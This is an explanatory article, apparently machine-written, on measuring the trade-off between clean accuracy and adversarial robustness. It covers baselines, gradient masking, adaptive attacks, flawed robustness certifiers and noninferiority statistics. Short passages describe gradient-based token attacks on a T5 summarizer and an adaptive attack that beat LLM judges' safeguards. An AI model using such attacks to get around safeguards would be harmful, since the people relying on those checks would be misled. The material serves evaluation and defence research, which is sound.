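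Someone deciding whether to deploy a robust model needs to compare it with the best ordinary model they could use instead. Which model is best depends on their data, their hardware and how fast they need answers. If a constraint works only with an older architecture, the user also gives up the advantages of newer ones, and should count that loss even though the constraint caused it only indirectly.

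Many papers compare a new robust model only with other robust models. This shows whether the method improves on earlier ones, but not how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, reports that its training method raised the clean accuracy of an ImageNet network from 64.02% to 65.48%, but the network that scored 64.02% had already undergone adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a "modest decrease" in clean accuracy relative to a "vanilla backbone". That backbone had also undergone adversarial training, so the decrease comes on top of the accuracy already lost to that training.

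### Weak baselines and unequal compute

A poorly trained baseline makes the accuracy loss from a constraint look smaller. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025), ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reached 89.27% clean accuracy and full adversarial training reached 78.73%, a loss of 10.5 points. The loss would be 16.1 points if measured against RobustBench's ordinary network, which reaches 94.78%. The smaller figure may still be a fair estimate of adversarial training's effect in that experiment, if both networks had equally short training, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a user would give up by choosing the robust network over a well-trained ordinary one.

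A poorly trained robust model makes the loss look larger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) applied a low-compute form of adversarial training to a WideResNet-28-10 and got 79.81% clean and 42.43% robust accuracy at 8/255. The clean accuracy is 15.0 points below that of RobustBench's ordinary network, while Wang and colleagues' network, with the same architecture, is only 2.3 points below it. The low-compute method's loss also depends on the threat model. Training against changes of 2/255 gave 89.02% clean accuracy, a loss of 5.8 points.

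Two models can use different amounts of compute even when they train for the same number of steps. Adversarial training commonly runs a ten-step attack on every picture, so each training step takes about nine times as much compute. With the same compute, an ordinary network could train longer or be larger. Similarly, the constrained language model of Newhouse and colleagues needed four times as many tokens to match the baseline. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* reduces the extra compute by attacking only the quarter of each batch closest to the decision boundary. This roughly halved the compute used for attacks and gave slightly higher clean and robust accuracy than full adversarial training in the same experiment.

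### The monotone model against two baselines

On CNN/DailyMail, the monotone summarization model of Cooper and colleagues scores 0.8 ROUGE-L points below the fine-tuned baseline and 2.4 below the pretrained T5-small. The 0.8-point gap is the better estimate of monotonicity's effect, because both models had almost the same fine-tuning. The results section lists six passes through the training data for the baseline and seven for the monotone model, but the appendix lists seven for both. An extra pass might have raised or lowered the baseline's score, since fine-tuning had already lowered it.

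A user who wants to summarize news would choose the pretrained model over the fine-tuned one, so the loss for this user is 2.4 points, or 9.0% of the score, instead of 3.2%. On XSUM the choice doesn't matter, because the two unconstrained models have the same score. T5-small is also far weaker than current language models, so the loss would be larger for a user who can pick any summarizer.

The gain in robustness has to be measured against the same baseline as the loss in accuracy. The constrained model's attack success rate is 44 points lower than the fine-tuned model's and 50 points lower than the pretrained model's. The 0.8-point loss is relative to the fine-tuned model, so pairing it with the 50-point gain would make the trade-off look better than it does against either baseline alone.

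### What adversarial training buys

Even a small loss is a bad bargain if another method gives more robustness for the same loss. For image classifiers, the main alternative to a built-in constraint is adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far more computation can take it on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures and fitted the results with formulas such as

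loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated pictures.

The formulas helped them choose better combinations of network and dataset size. One network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point more than an earlier network with 267 million parameters and the same training compute. Their largest network reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. But the formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available at the time. These predictions extrapolate across almost nine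 orders of magnitude of compute and assume training methods stay the same, so the exact figures are very uncertain.

Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network got wrong. They couldn't reliably recognize the original class in 727 of them, and some clearly showed a different class. If people got all the other attacked pictures right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Three people are a very small sample, but the result limits what we can conclude from the distances Yang and colleagues measured. Existing CIFAR-10 pictures with different labels are far apart, yet an attack of the usual size can turn some of them into pictures that people would label differently.

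Progress has been slow since then. Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first in an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench ranking. MeanSparse had seemed to raise that network's robust accuracy to 75.28%, but a better attack lowered the figure to 73.10%.

For text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much compute adversarial training needs to cut the success rate of a strong token-replacement attack to 10% while keeping clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. The models are classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models. In spam detection, larger models reached this target with a smaller share of their pretraining compute. The attack used in training mattered, because no model of any size reached the target after training on random token replacements. These results are for classifiers, so they aren't comparable with the monotone summarizer's 19%,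 but they make adversarial training an obvious competitor. Cooper and colleagues didn't test an adversarially trained T5-small.

### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

One can also keep the ordinary classifier and combine it with a robust one, as Incer and colleagues did for malware. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, add up the two classifiers' outputs for each class:

mixed score = (1 − α) × (1 if the ordinary classifier picks this class, otherwise 0) + α × (the robust classifier's probability).

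Suppose α is 0.6, the ordinary classifier picks "dog", and the robust classifier gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 45%. The mixed scores are 0.30 for "cat" and 0.67 for "dog", so the answer is "dog". If the robust classifier instead gives "cat" 95% and "dog" 3%, the scores are 0.57 and about 0.42, and the answer is "cat". In general, the robust classifier's choice is the answer if the probability it gives that choice exceeds the probability it gives the ordinary classifier's choice by more than (1 − α)/α.

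This works because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The accurate classifier can therefore correct the robust one's low-confidence mistakes on ordinary pictures, while the robust one is often confident enough to overrule a wrong answer on attacked pictures. Bai and colleagues widen this difference in confidence by transforming the robust classifier's scores so that small leads shrink and large ones grow. They choose α and the three numbers in the transformation by searching on a small set of pictures, without retraining either network.

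This table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary (%) | Robust (%) | Mixture (%) | Extra computation per picture, compared with the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 39% |
| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | 101% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture recovers almost half of the 16.2-point gap in clean accuracy between the robust classifier and the ordinary one, and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. Choosing between the two classifiers at random would be far worse. On CIFAR-10, a random choice set to match the mixture's clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy of only about 45%.

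Some of the benefit comes from extra data, because the ordinary classifiers were pretrained on large image collections. But Bai and colleagues also mixed two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and one with TRADES. The mixture gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than TRADES networks trained with different weights on robustness. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the smaller TRADES network, but they hadn't adjusted its training settings to its size, so it too may be a weak baseline.

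### The frontier

Plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy shows the available trade-offs. The robust accuracies here are the lowest that RobustBench or Bai and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 under perturbations of about 8/255.

| Point | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| B | TRADES (2019) | 84.92 | 53.08 |
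| C | Adversarial training with extra data (2020) | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| D | Adversarial training with 50 million generated pictures (2023) | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| E | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| F | Bai and colleagues' mixture | 95.19 | 69.71 |
| G | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0 |
| H | Ordinary ResNet-152 used in the mixture | 98.50 | 0 |

```
Robust accuracy (%)
 75 |                             E
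 70 |                            D     F
 65 |                     C
 60 |
 55 |   B
 50 |
 45 |         A
 40 |
 35 |
 30 |
 25 |
 20 |
 15 |
 10 |
  5 |
  0 |                                G           H
    +-------------------------------------------------
     84          88          92          96          100
                   Clean accuracy (%)
```

A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on one. Of these eight, only E, F and H qualify. Moving from E to F gains 1.5 points of clean accuracy but loses 4.0 points of robust accuracy. The ordinary network G isn't on the frontier, because the mixture beats it on both measures. Comparing the mixture with G therefore makes robustness seem to require no loss of clean accuracy, even though the mixture is 3.3 points below H.

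A new constraint is attractive if it moves the frontier of clean and robust accuracy up or to the right. For a device with little memory, the frontier should include only small models. RobustBench lists a small PreActResNet-18 with 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy after training on 100 million generated images. The best dense ResNet-18 in the pruning benchmark of Piras and colleagues, a network with nearly the same design, had 81.30% and 49.48%. At that size, more data can therefore improve both figures without a new constraint.

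All points in such a plot must share a threat model. The largest LipNeXt, with 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy, would appear well above E, but its certificates cover far smaller changes. The plot also doesn't show which models come with guarantees. One small network on RobustBench is far below the frontier, with 44.73% clean and 32.64% robust accuracy, but it comes with proofs for 32.24% of the pictures. Someone who needs proofs against attacks of this size might prefer it to E.

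Cooper and colleagues report only three points for summarization. To see whether monotonicity moves the frontier, researchers would need to add T5-small models with different amounts of adversarial training and test all the models under the same attacks.

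## Is the gain in robustness real?

A loss of clean performance is worth accepting only if the constraint really makes the model more robust. Most of the evidence that it does comes from failed attacks, and a better attack might have succeeded.

### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so they depend on what the slope at an input reveals about the function nearby. Gradient masking is a defect in which the gradients mislead the attack although damaging inputs still exist. Consider the function

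f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.05))).

The sigmoid function σ(1000(x − 0.05)) has a slope of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ at x = 0, which suggests that changing x has no effect, but raising x to 0.1 moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1. Requiring the function to be monotone wouldn't prevent this jump, because it already is. A Lipschitz bound of 1 would prevent it, because the slope reaches 250 at x = 0.05. A proved Lipschitz bound limits the slope everywhere, whereas a saturated unit may be steep just outside its flat regions. Constraints that encourage saturation therefore make gradient masking more likely, meaning that small gradients can make a network look more robust than it is.

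Saturation can even make a computed gradient exactly zero. Nayebi and Ganguli proposed in 2017 that networks could be protected by pushing their units into saturation. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained small networks this way. A one-step gradient attack cut an ordinary sigmoid network's accuracy from 98% to 2.5%, but cut a saturated network's accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%. For 97.9% of the pictures, every entry of the saturated network's gradient was zero, so the attack left those pictures unchanged.

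The zeros came from rounding. If a unit's weighted sum is 20, the sigmoid's value is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The slope of a sigmoid with value s is s(1 − s), so the computed slope is zero. Dividing the weighted sum by 4 gives a value of 0.993 and a usable slope of 0.0066. Brendel and Bethge made a change of this kind only while calculating the gradient, then gave the resulting pictures to the original saturated network, whose accuracy dropped to 1.7%.

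Large output scores can cause the same problem in any classifier. If the correct class scores 20 higher than the others, its probability also rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. Dividing its scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the same attack far more effective. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients from rounding in ordinary networks trained on voting data, so masking can occur even in models that nobody has tried to defend.

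*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, caused by operations without a usable slope, random changes to the input or the network, or chains of computation so long that the gradients vanished or exploded. New attacks broke one of the seven partially and the other six completely, reducing the accuracy of those six to 9% or less when they were used without adversarial training. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

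### Checks for masking

An attacker who knows the whole model can do everything a less informed attacker can, and an attacker allowed larger changes can still make small ones. So if a weaker attack does better than a stronger one, something is wrong with the stronger one. Athalye and colleagues turned this reasoning into a list of warning signs, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) extended into a checklist.

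| Test | What should happen | Sign of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without gradients | It succeeds less often than the gradient attack | It succeeds more often |
| Inputs made to fool another model | They succeed less often than a direct attack | They succeed more often |
| Many gradient steps instead of one | Success rises | Success falls |
| Larger permitted changes | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing | Accuracy levels off or rises |
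| Random changes | They find nothing that the gradient attack missed | They find new damaging inputs |

An attack can work without gradients by making small random changes to an input and estimating from the outputs which direction raises the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, a November 2026 study of classifiers that compare each input with training examples, used an attack of this kind called SPSA. The study reports that SPSA was weaker than the gradient attack on every type of model except one, which it therefore judges to have masked gradients. The comparison should also cover individual inputs, because an average can hide a group of inputs on which only the gradient-free attack works. Gradient-free attacks may need over 100,000 queries per input, and they often fail against models that behave randomly.

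A transfer attack creates damaging inputs using a substitute model and then tries them on the defended model, so it doesn't need the defended model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute that is as similar as possible to the defended model, such as the undefended baseline. *Fluently Lying* (2026) tests an object detector this way and finds that transferred attacks had no effect, while direct attacks had a strong effect. This is evidence against gradient masking, though the study leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to later work. A failed transfer attack means little by itself, since the substitute may be too different from the defended model. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes this point and lists an image-cleaning defence whose reported accuracy of 75% on ImageNet fell to 0% under stronger attacks.

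An attacker with a large enough budget can defeat any classifier. If the attacker can change each pixel value by half its range, they can turn every picture the same plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. If a model still has 40% accuracy on ten equally common classes at this budget, the attack has missed changes that would fool the model, and the accuracy measured at smaller budgets may also be too high. Carlini and colleagues also advise doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the model misclassifies more inputs.

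Replacing the gradient with random noise also tests directly whether it contains useful information. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress a picture before classifying it. For one of them, the attack was about as effective with noise as with the real gradient. The real gradient was therefore of little use to the attack, and the study attributes the defence's apparent robustness to masking.

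Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes treating the five warning signs as a complete test, because some defences with masked gradients show none of them. Carlini and colleagues had already warned that their checklist was neither necessary nor sufficient. A warning sign is strong evidence of a problem, but finding no warning signs is weaker evidence that there is no problem.

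### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how a defence works to try to get around it. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. The rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero. Athalye and colleagues run the defended network with rounding included, but calculate the gradient as if rounding left each value unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to inputs that the network misclassifies. For defences that act randomly, they average the gradient over many random draws.

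Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and researchers have an incentive not to try too hard against their own work. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two follow the gradient with steps that shrink when progress stalls. A third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth uses only queries. One of the gradient attacks replaces cross-entropy with

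−(correct score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the scores are 30, 10 and 5 and the first class is correct, the loss is −20/25 = −0.8. Dividing all the scores by 10 doesn't change the loss, so large scores can't make the gradient vanish as they can with cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, because it doesn't adapt to the defence. When several attacks are used, an input should count as robust only if all of them fail on it. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of inputs but never on the same ones, robust accuracy is 40%, although testing with either attack alone would give 70%.

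How to evaluate robustness is still unsettled in 2026. *Auto-ART* (2026), an overview from April, finds that no single procedure works for deterministic models, randomized ones, models with several kinds of input and AI agents. It cites evidence that even TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings and so appear more robust than it is, and a benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing, even where average accuracy across attacks had improved. Defences for language models have the same problem. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that an adaptive attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against language models that grade other models' answers, despite their built-in safeguards.

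### Certificates can be wrong

A valid proof of robustness holds against every attack within its radius, so masking can't affect it. But the program that issues the certificate may contain errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three in the code for GloRo, a 2021 method that estimates a network's Lipschitz constants during training and uses them to certify its predictions.

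The most damaging flaw in GloRo's code made it underestimate the Lipschitz constant of layers with small weights. To demonstrate this, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with no protection against attacks. They then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged. The code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 certified pictures out of the 10,000 in the test set. Someone could publish such a network as robust, and users who checked it with this code would believe the claim.

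A second error affected ties. If all of a network's scores are equal, the input lies on the decision boundary and a tiny change can alter the prediction. The code certified such inputs as robust at every radius, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for them. The third error came from rounding. For extremely small weights, the code calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0, which implies that no change to the input can affect the output.

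Apart from these errors, GloRo estimates the constant by power iteration, which approaches the correct value from below. Power iteration repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a vector, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a constant of 2. Power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. The certificate divides the margin by the estimate, so stopping at 1.58 would make the safe radius 26% too large.

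Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which in each round multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose. After n rounds, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes the square root n more times. For the same matrix, this gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 after zero, one and two rounds. All three are above the true value of 2, so stopping early only makes the certificate more cautious.

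They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. On networks trained in the normal way, GloRo's errors made little difference. The verified certifier gave a certified robust accuracy of 95.40% on MNIST, 0.01 percentage points below GloRo's figure, and 35.95% on CIFAR-10, 0.22 points below. Calculating the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. The certifier handles only simple networks, and its proof assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic, which no deployed network does.

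The same gap affects larger models. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt trains at reduced precision to save computation, so whether its bound holds depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. This doesn't show that its published certificates are wrong. Attacking certified predictions within their certified radius is a safeguard that takes little computation, and a single successful attack reveals an error. This test would have immediately exposed the altered MNIST network.

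### The monotone model and masked gradients

The monotone summarization model's large gain in robustness appears only under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients. Cooper and colleagues searched for their universal triggers without gradients, and the models' results under these triggers barely differed. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, but so would triggers too weak to harm any model.

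Cooper and colleagues' explanation, that saturated units weaken the gradients, makes masking a serious possibility, because Carlini and colleagues list saturating activation functions among its causes. But smaller gradients alone wouldn't stop HotFlip, which picks the five positions with the largest gradients and, at each one, the replacement token that best matches the gradient's direction. If every gradient shrank to a tenth of its size, HotFlip would choose the same tokens. So either saturation changes which replacements look most damaging, which would be masking, or the monotone model really is less sensitive to them, which would be a real gain.

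Several experiments could tell these apart. Researchers could give the monotone model the altered articles that damage the baseline. They could try many replacements at each position without using gradients and keep the most damaging one, or raise the limit from five tokens to fifty and check that the damage keeps growing. An adaptive attack could calculate gradients on a less saturated version of the feed-forward sublayers, as Brendel and Bethge did for sigmoid networks. It could also choose positions by attention, as Chen, Long and colleagues (2023) did in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, which attacks the words that receive the most attention while the model writes its summary. Cooper and colleagues left attention unconstrained, so saturation in the feed-forward sublayers would interfere less with this choice.

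### The drop and the score under attack

Even if the attack is sound, a classifier whose accuracy drops less under attack isn't necessarily more accurate under attack. Suppose one classifier classifies 90% of clean inputs correctly and the attack succeeds on 40% of those, while another classifies 60% correctly and the attack succeeds on 20% of those. The second has half the attack success rate, but it gets only 48% of attacked inputs right, compared with 54% for the first.

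Cooper and colleagues report only drops in performance under attack. Their attack success rates of 19% and 63% are the shares of articles on which the loss rose by more than 10%. Adding the average rise to the clean loss gives an estimate of the loss under attack. The clean loss can be either the final validation loss or a rough estimate of the attacked articles' starting loss, found by dividing the average absolute rise by the average relative rise.

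| Model | Estimate from validation loss | Estimate from the attacked articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained T5-small | not reported | 1.97 + 0.42 = 2.39 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 2.21 + 0.35 = 2.56 | 2.16 + 0.35 = 2.51 |
| Monotone | 2.54 + 0.14 = 2.68 | 2.69 + 0.14 = 2.83 |

By both estimates, the monotone model has a higher loss under attack than the baseline, although its loss rises much less. In the first column, the baseline's loss under attack (2.56) is about the same as the monotone model's loss on clean inputs (2.54). The pretrained model has the highest attack success rate of the three but the lowest estimated loss under attack.

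These are rough estimates. The validation losses come from dialogues, scientific abstracts and other training material, while the attacks used news articles, so the first column adds figures from different samples. The second column treats an average of ratios as a ratio of averages, which can be wrong if the loss varies a lot between articles. Both methods put the models in the same order, but they can't replace a direct measurement.

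Readers of summaries also don't care about loss, and the monotone model could score higher than the baseline on ROUGE-L under attack. Its clean ROUGE-L score is only 3.2% below the baseline's, while its validation loss is 15% higher. If the attack lowered ROUGE-L by 10% for the baseline and 3% for the monotone model, the scores would be 22.5 and 23.5. With drops of 4% and 1%, both would score 24.0. The paper gives no ROUGE scores under attack in its results or appendix, so there is no way to tell which case is closer to the truth.

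Measuring summary quality under attack is practical, since Chen and colleagues evaluate summarizers on clean, noisy and attacked versions of the same kind of news articles. To test the monotone model this way, researchers would have each model summarize the 100 attacked articles and report its ROUGE-L before and after the attack. Readers could calculate the drop from those two scores, but they couldn't tell from the drop alone which model writes the better summary of an attacked article.

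## Can a small loss be told from noise?

On 200 CNN/DailyMail articles, the monotone summarization model scored 24.2 in ROUGE-L and its fine-tuned baseline scored 25.0. Other articles or another training run would have given slightly different averages, so the true loss may be larger than 0.8 points, or there may be no loss at all. Cooper and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of 22.7 to 25.6 for the monotone model and 23.6 to 26.4 for the baseline. A sample of 200 articles is too small to rule out a loss of 1 or even 1.5 points. Yet they cite the "substantial overlap" of such intervals as evidence that the monotone model remains competitive, and they list "lossless distillation" among their contributions.

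### Overlapping intervals and missing significance

An average varies from one sample of examples to the next, and the standard error measures how much. It equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of examples. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average. The baseline's interval extends 1.4 points on each side, so its standard error is about 0.71 points, and the standard deviation of the individual summaries' scores is about 10 points.

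Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their average scores. If the averages vary independently, this is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is smaller than SE₁ + SE₂. The models' intervals can therefore overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, meaning that its own 95% interval excludes zero. In the same experiment, the pretrained T5-small scored 26.6, with an interval of 25.0 to 28.1, which overlaps the monotone model's. But the monotone model scored 2.4 points lower, and the interval for that difference, about 0.3 to 4.5 points, excludes zero.

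A difference that isn't significant may still be real, because the test may have had little chance of detecting it. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If the monotone model's true loss is 0.8 points, a test that treats the two averages as independent has only about a 12% chance of detecting it with 200 articles. Someone who concluded from a nonsignificant result that the models were equally accurate would be wrong about seven times in eight.

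*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that such weak tests are common in language research. It estimated that a test on the sentiment benchmark SST-2 needs an improvement of about 1.0 point to have 80% power, but the average improvement claimed in papers was 0.57 points. In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 point in BLEU, which, like ROUGE, counts shared word sequences.

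The problem also affects compressed language models, whose developers often describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) analysed 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 1,207 of them, the data neither revealed a significant difference nor showed that the accuracies were within 2 points of each other.

With enough data, even an effect too small to matter is likely to be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) makes this point about its own sample of more than 11,000 paired trials. A significance test therefore can't show whether a loss is small enough to accept.

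### The noninferiority test

Drug regulators use a test designed for this question. As FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains, the starting assumption is that the new drug is worse than the existing one by at least a stated margin. The trial has to produce evidence against that assumption. For a constrained model, the test works as follows:

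1. Before the evaluation, fix a margin M, the largest loss that would be acceptable for the model's intended use.
2. Run both models on the same examples. For each example, subtract the baseline's score from the constrained model's score.
3. Calculate the average of these differences and its 95% confidence interval.
4. Accept the constrained model as noninferior only if the whole interval lies above −M.

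The final step of an equivalence test is stricter because the whole interval must lie between −M and +M. This table applies each test to four possible results, with a margin of 1 point.

| 95% interval for constrained minus baseline | Significant difference? | Noninferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 to +0.3 | no | yes | yes |
| −1.4 to +0.6 | no | no | no |
| −0.9 to −0.3 | yes, worse | yes | yes |
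| +0.4 to +1.6 | yes, better | yes | no |

In the second row, a significance test would find no significant difference, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes losses above 1 point, so the data don't show that the loss is acceptable. Having too few examples widens the interval, which makes a "no significant difference" result easier to get but the noninferiority test harder to pass.

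In the third row, the constrained model is worse, but by less than the margin. The FDA lists this among the possible outcomes of a drug trial. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, has a similar result. Four language models had significantly different accuracies in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

The last row shows why a noninferiority test suits constrained models better than an equivalence test does, since nobody would reject a constraint for improving clean performance. An equivalence test makes sense when a difference in either direction matters, for example when claiming that two training methods are interchangeable.

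Papers also differ in the interval they use. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), both tests normally use a 95% interval. A model whose true loss equals the margin then has a 2.5% chance of passing. Singh and some other machine learning researchers use a 90% interval, which raises that chance to 5%.

### Margins set too late and tests that see too little

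The test loses much of its value if someone chooses the margin after seeing the results. A researcher whose interval reaches down to −1.9 could declare that a loss of 2 points is acceptable. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), if a trial of feasible size can't exclude a relevant loss, its sponsors should acknowledge this and not pick a margin that the trial can meet. EMA also considers it rarely acceptable to turn a trial that failed to show an improvement into a noninferiority trial.

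Machine learning papers rarely state a margin. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs about as well as its original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points but discloses that its researchers chose it after seeing the data. Its conclusions hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a rather narrow range. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one its data would have met, which readers can compare with the loss they would accept.

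A poor experiment can also make two models look more alike than they are. If the test articles are so simple that even a bad summarizer does well on them, the difference will be close to zero whatever the constraint does. The EMA calls the ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity", and warns that a lack of it raises the risk of wrongly concluding that a drug is noninferior. Researchers can check for it in a trial by giving a third group of patients a placebo. Similarly, they could include a deliberately weakened model in an evaluation of summarizers, such as one whose training was stopped early, and check that it scores lower.

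### Why the comparison should be paired

Some articles are much easier than others for both models to summarize. Suppose the baseline scores 40, 25 and 10 on three articles and the constrained model scores 39, 24 and 9.5. Each model's scores range over about 30 points, but the differences between the models are −1, −1 and −0.5. Comparing the models on each article removes most of the variation that comes from the articles.

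Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. If r is 0, pairing brings no benefit. If r is 0.7 and the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference by 45%. Getting the same precision without pairing would take 3.3 times as many examples. Miller recommends that papers report r along with the paired difference and its standard error.

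When two classifiers are tested on the same examples, only the examples that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If these make up a share d of n examples and the two accuracies are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a language model differed by 0.58 points in accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems, but exactly one of them was right on 17.7% of the problems. At that rate, a test would need about 2,730 problems to have an 80% chance of showing that the models were equivalent within 2 points, even if they were equally accurate.

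The same formula gives the smallest difference detectable with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Suppose that for 10% of the images, exactly one of two networks is right. The 95% interval then extends 0.62 points to each side of the measured difference. Replacing LipNeXt's activation function lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points, about the smallest difference that would be significant under this assumption.

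These formulas assume that the examples are independent. If a test set has several questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong. On the DROP reading test, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when questions were grouped by passage, but only 0.44 when they were all treated as independent. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a noninferiority test for such grouped data.

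### The 0.8-point loss again

We can now apply the test to the monotone model. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.74 for the monotone model and 0.71 for the baseline. Treated as independent, they give a standard error of 1.03 for the difference, and a 95% interval of

−0.8 ± 1.96 × 1.03, or about −2.8 to +1.2.

Both models summarized the same dataset, so a paired comparison should be more precise. Cooper and colleagues don't report the correlation between the models' scores. If it is 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.56 and the interval runs from about −1.9 to +0.3. Both intervals extend below −1.5, so the monotone model fails the noninferiority test at margins of 1 and 1.5 points. With a correlation of 0.7, the smallest margin it could have met is 1.9 points, or 7.6% of the baseline's score.

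This doesn't show that the monotone model is unacceptable, because the data are also consistent with no loss. The other scores are no more conclusive. With the same assumed correlation, the interval for ROUGE-1 is −2.5 to −0.1, so the loss of 1.3 points would be significant even though the published intervals overlap. On XSUM, the interval for ROUGE-L is −0.9 to +0.1, which is within a margin of 1 point. But XSUM scores are only about half as high as those on CNN/DailyMail, so 1 point is 7.5% of the baseline's score on XSUM and 4% on CNN/DailyMail.

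All of these figures depend on the assumed correlation. Cooper and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the articles, so they must have had a score for each one. If they published those scores, readers could calculate the correlation instead of assuming it.

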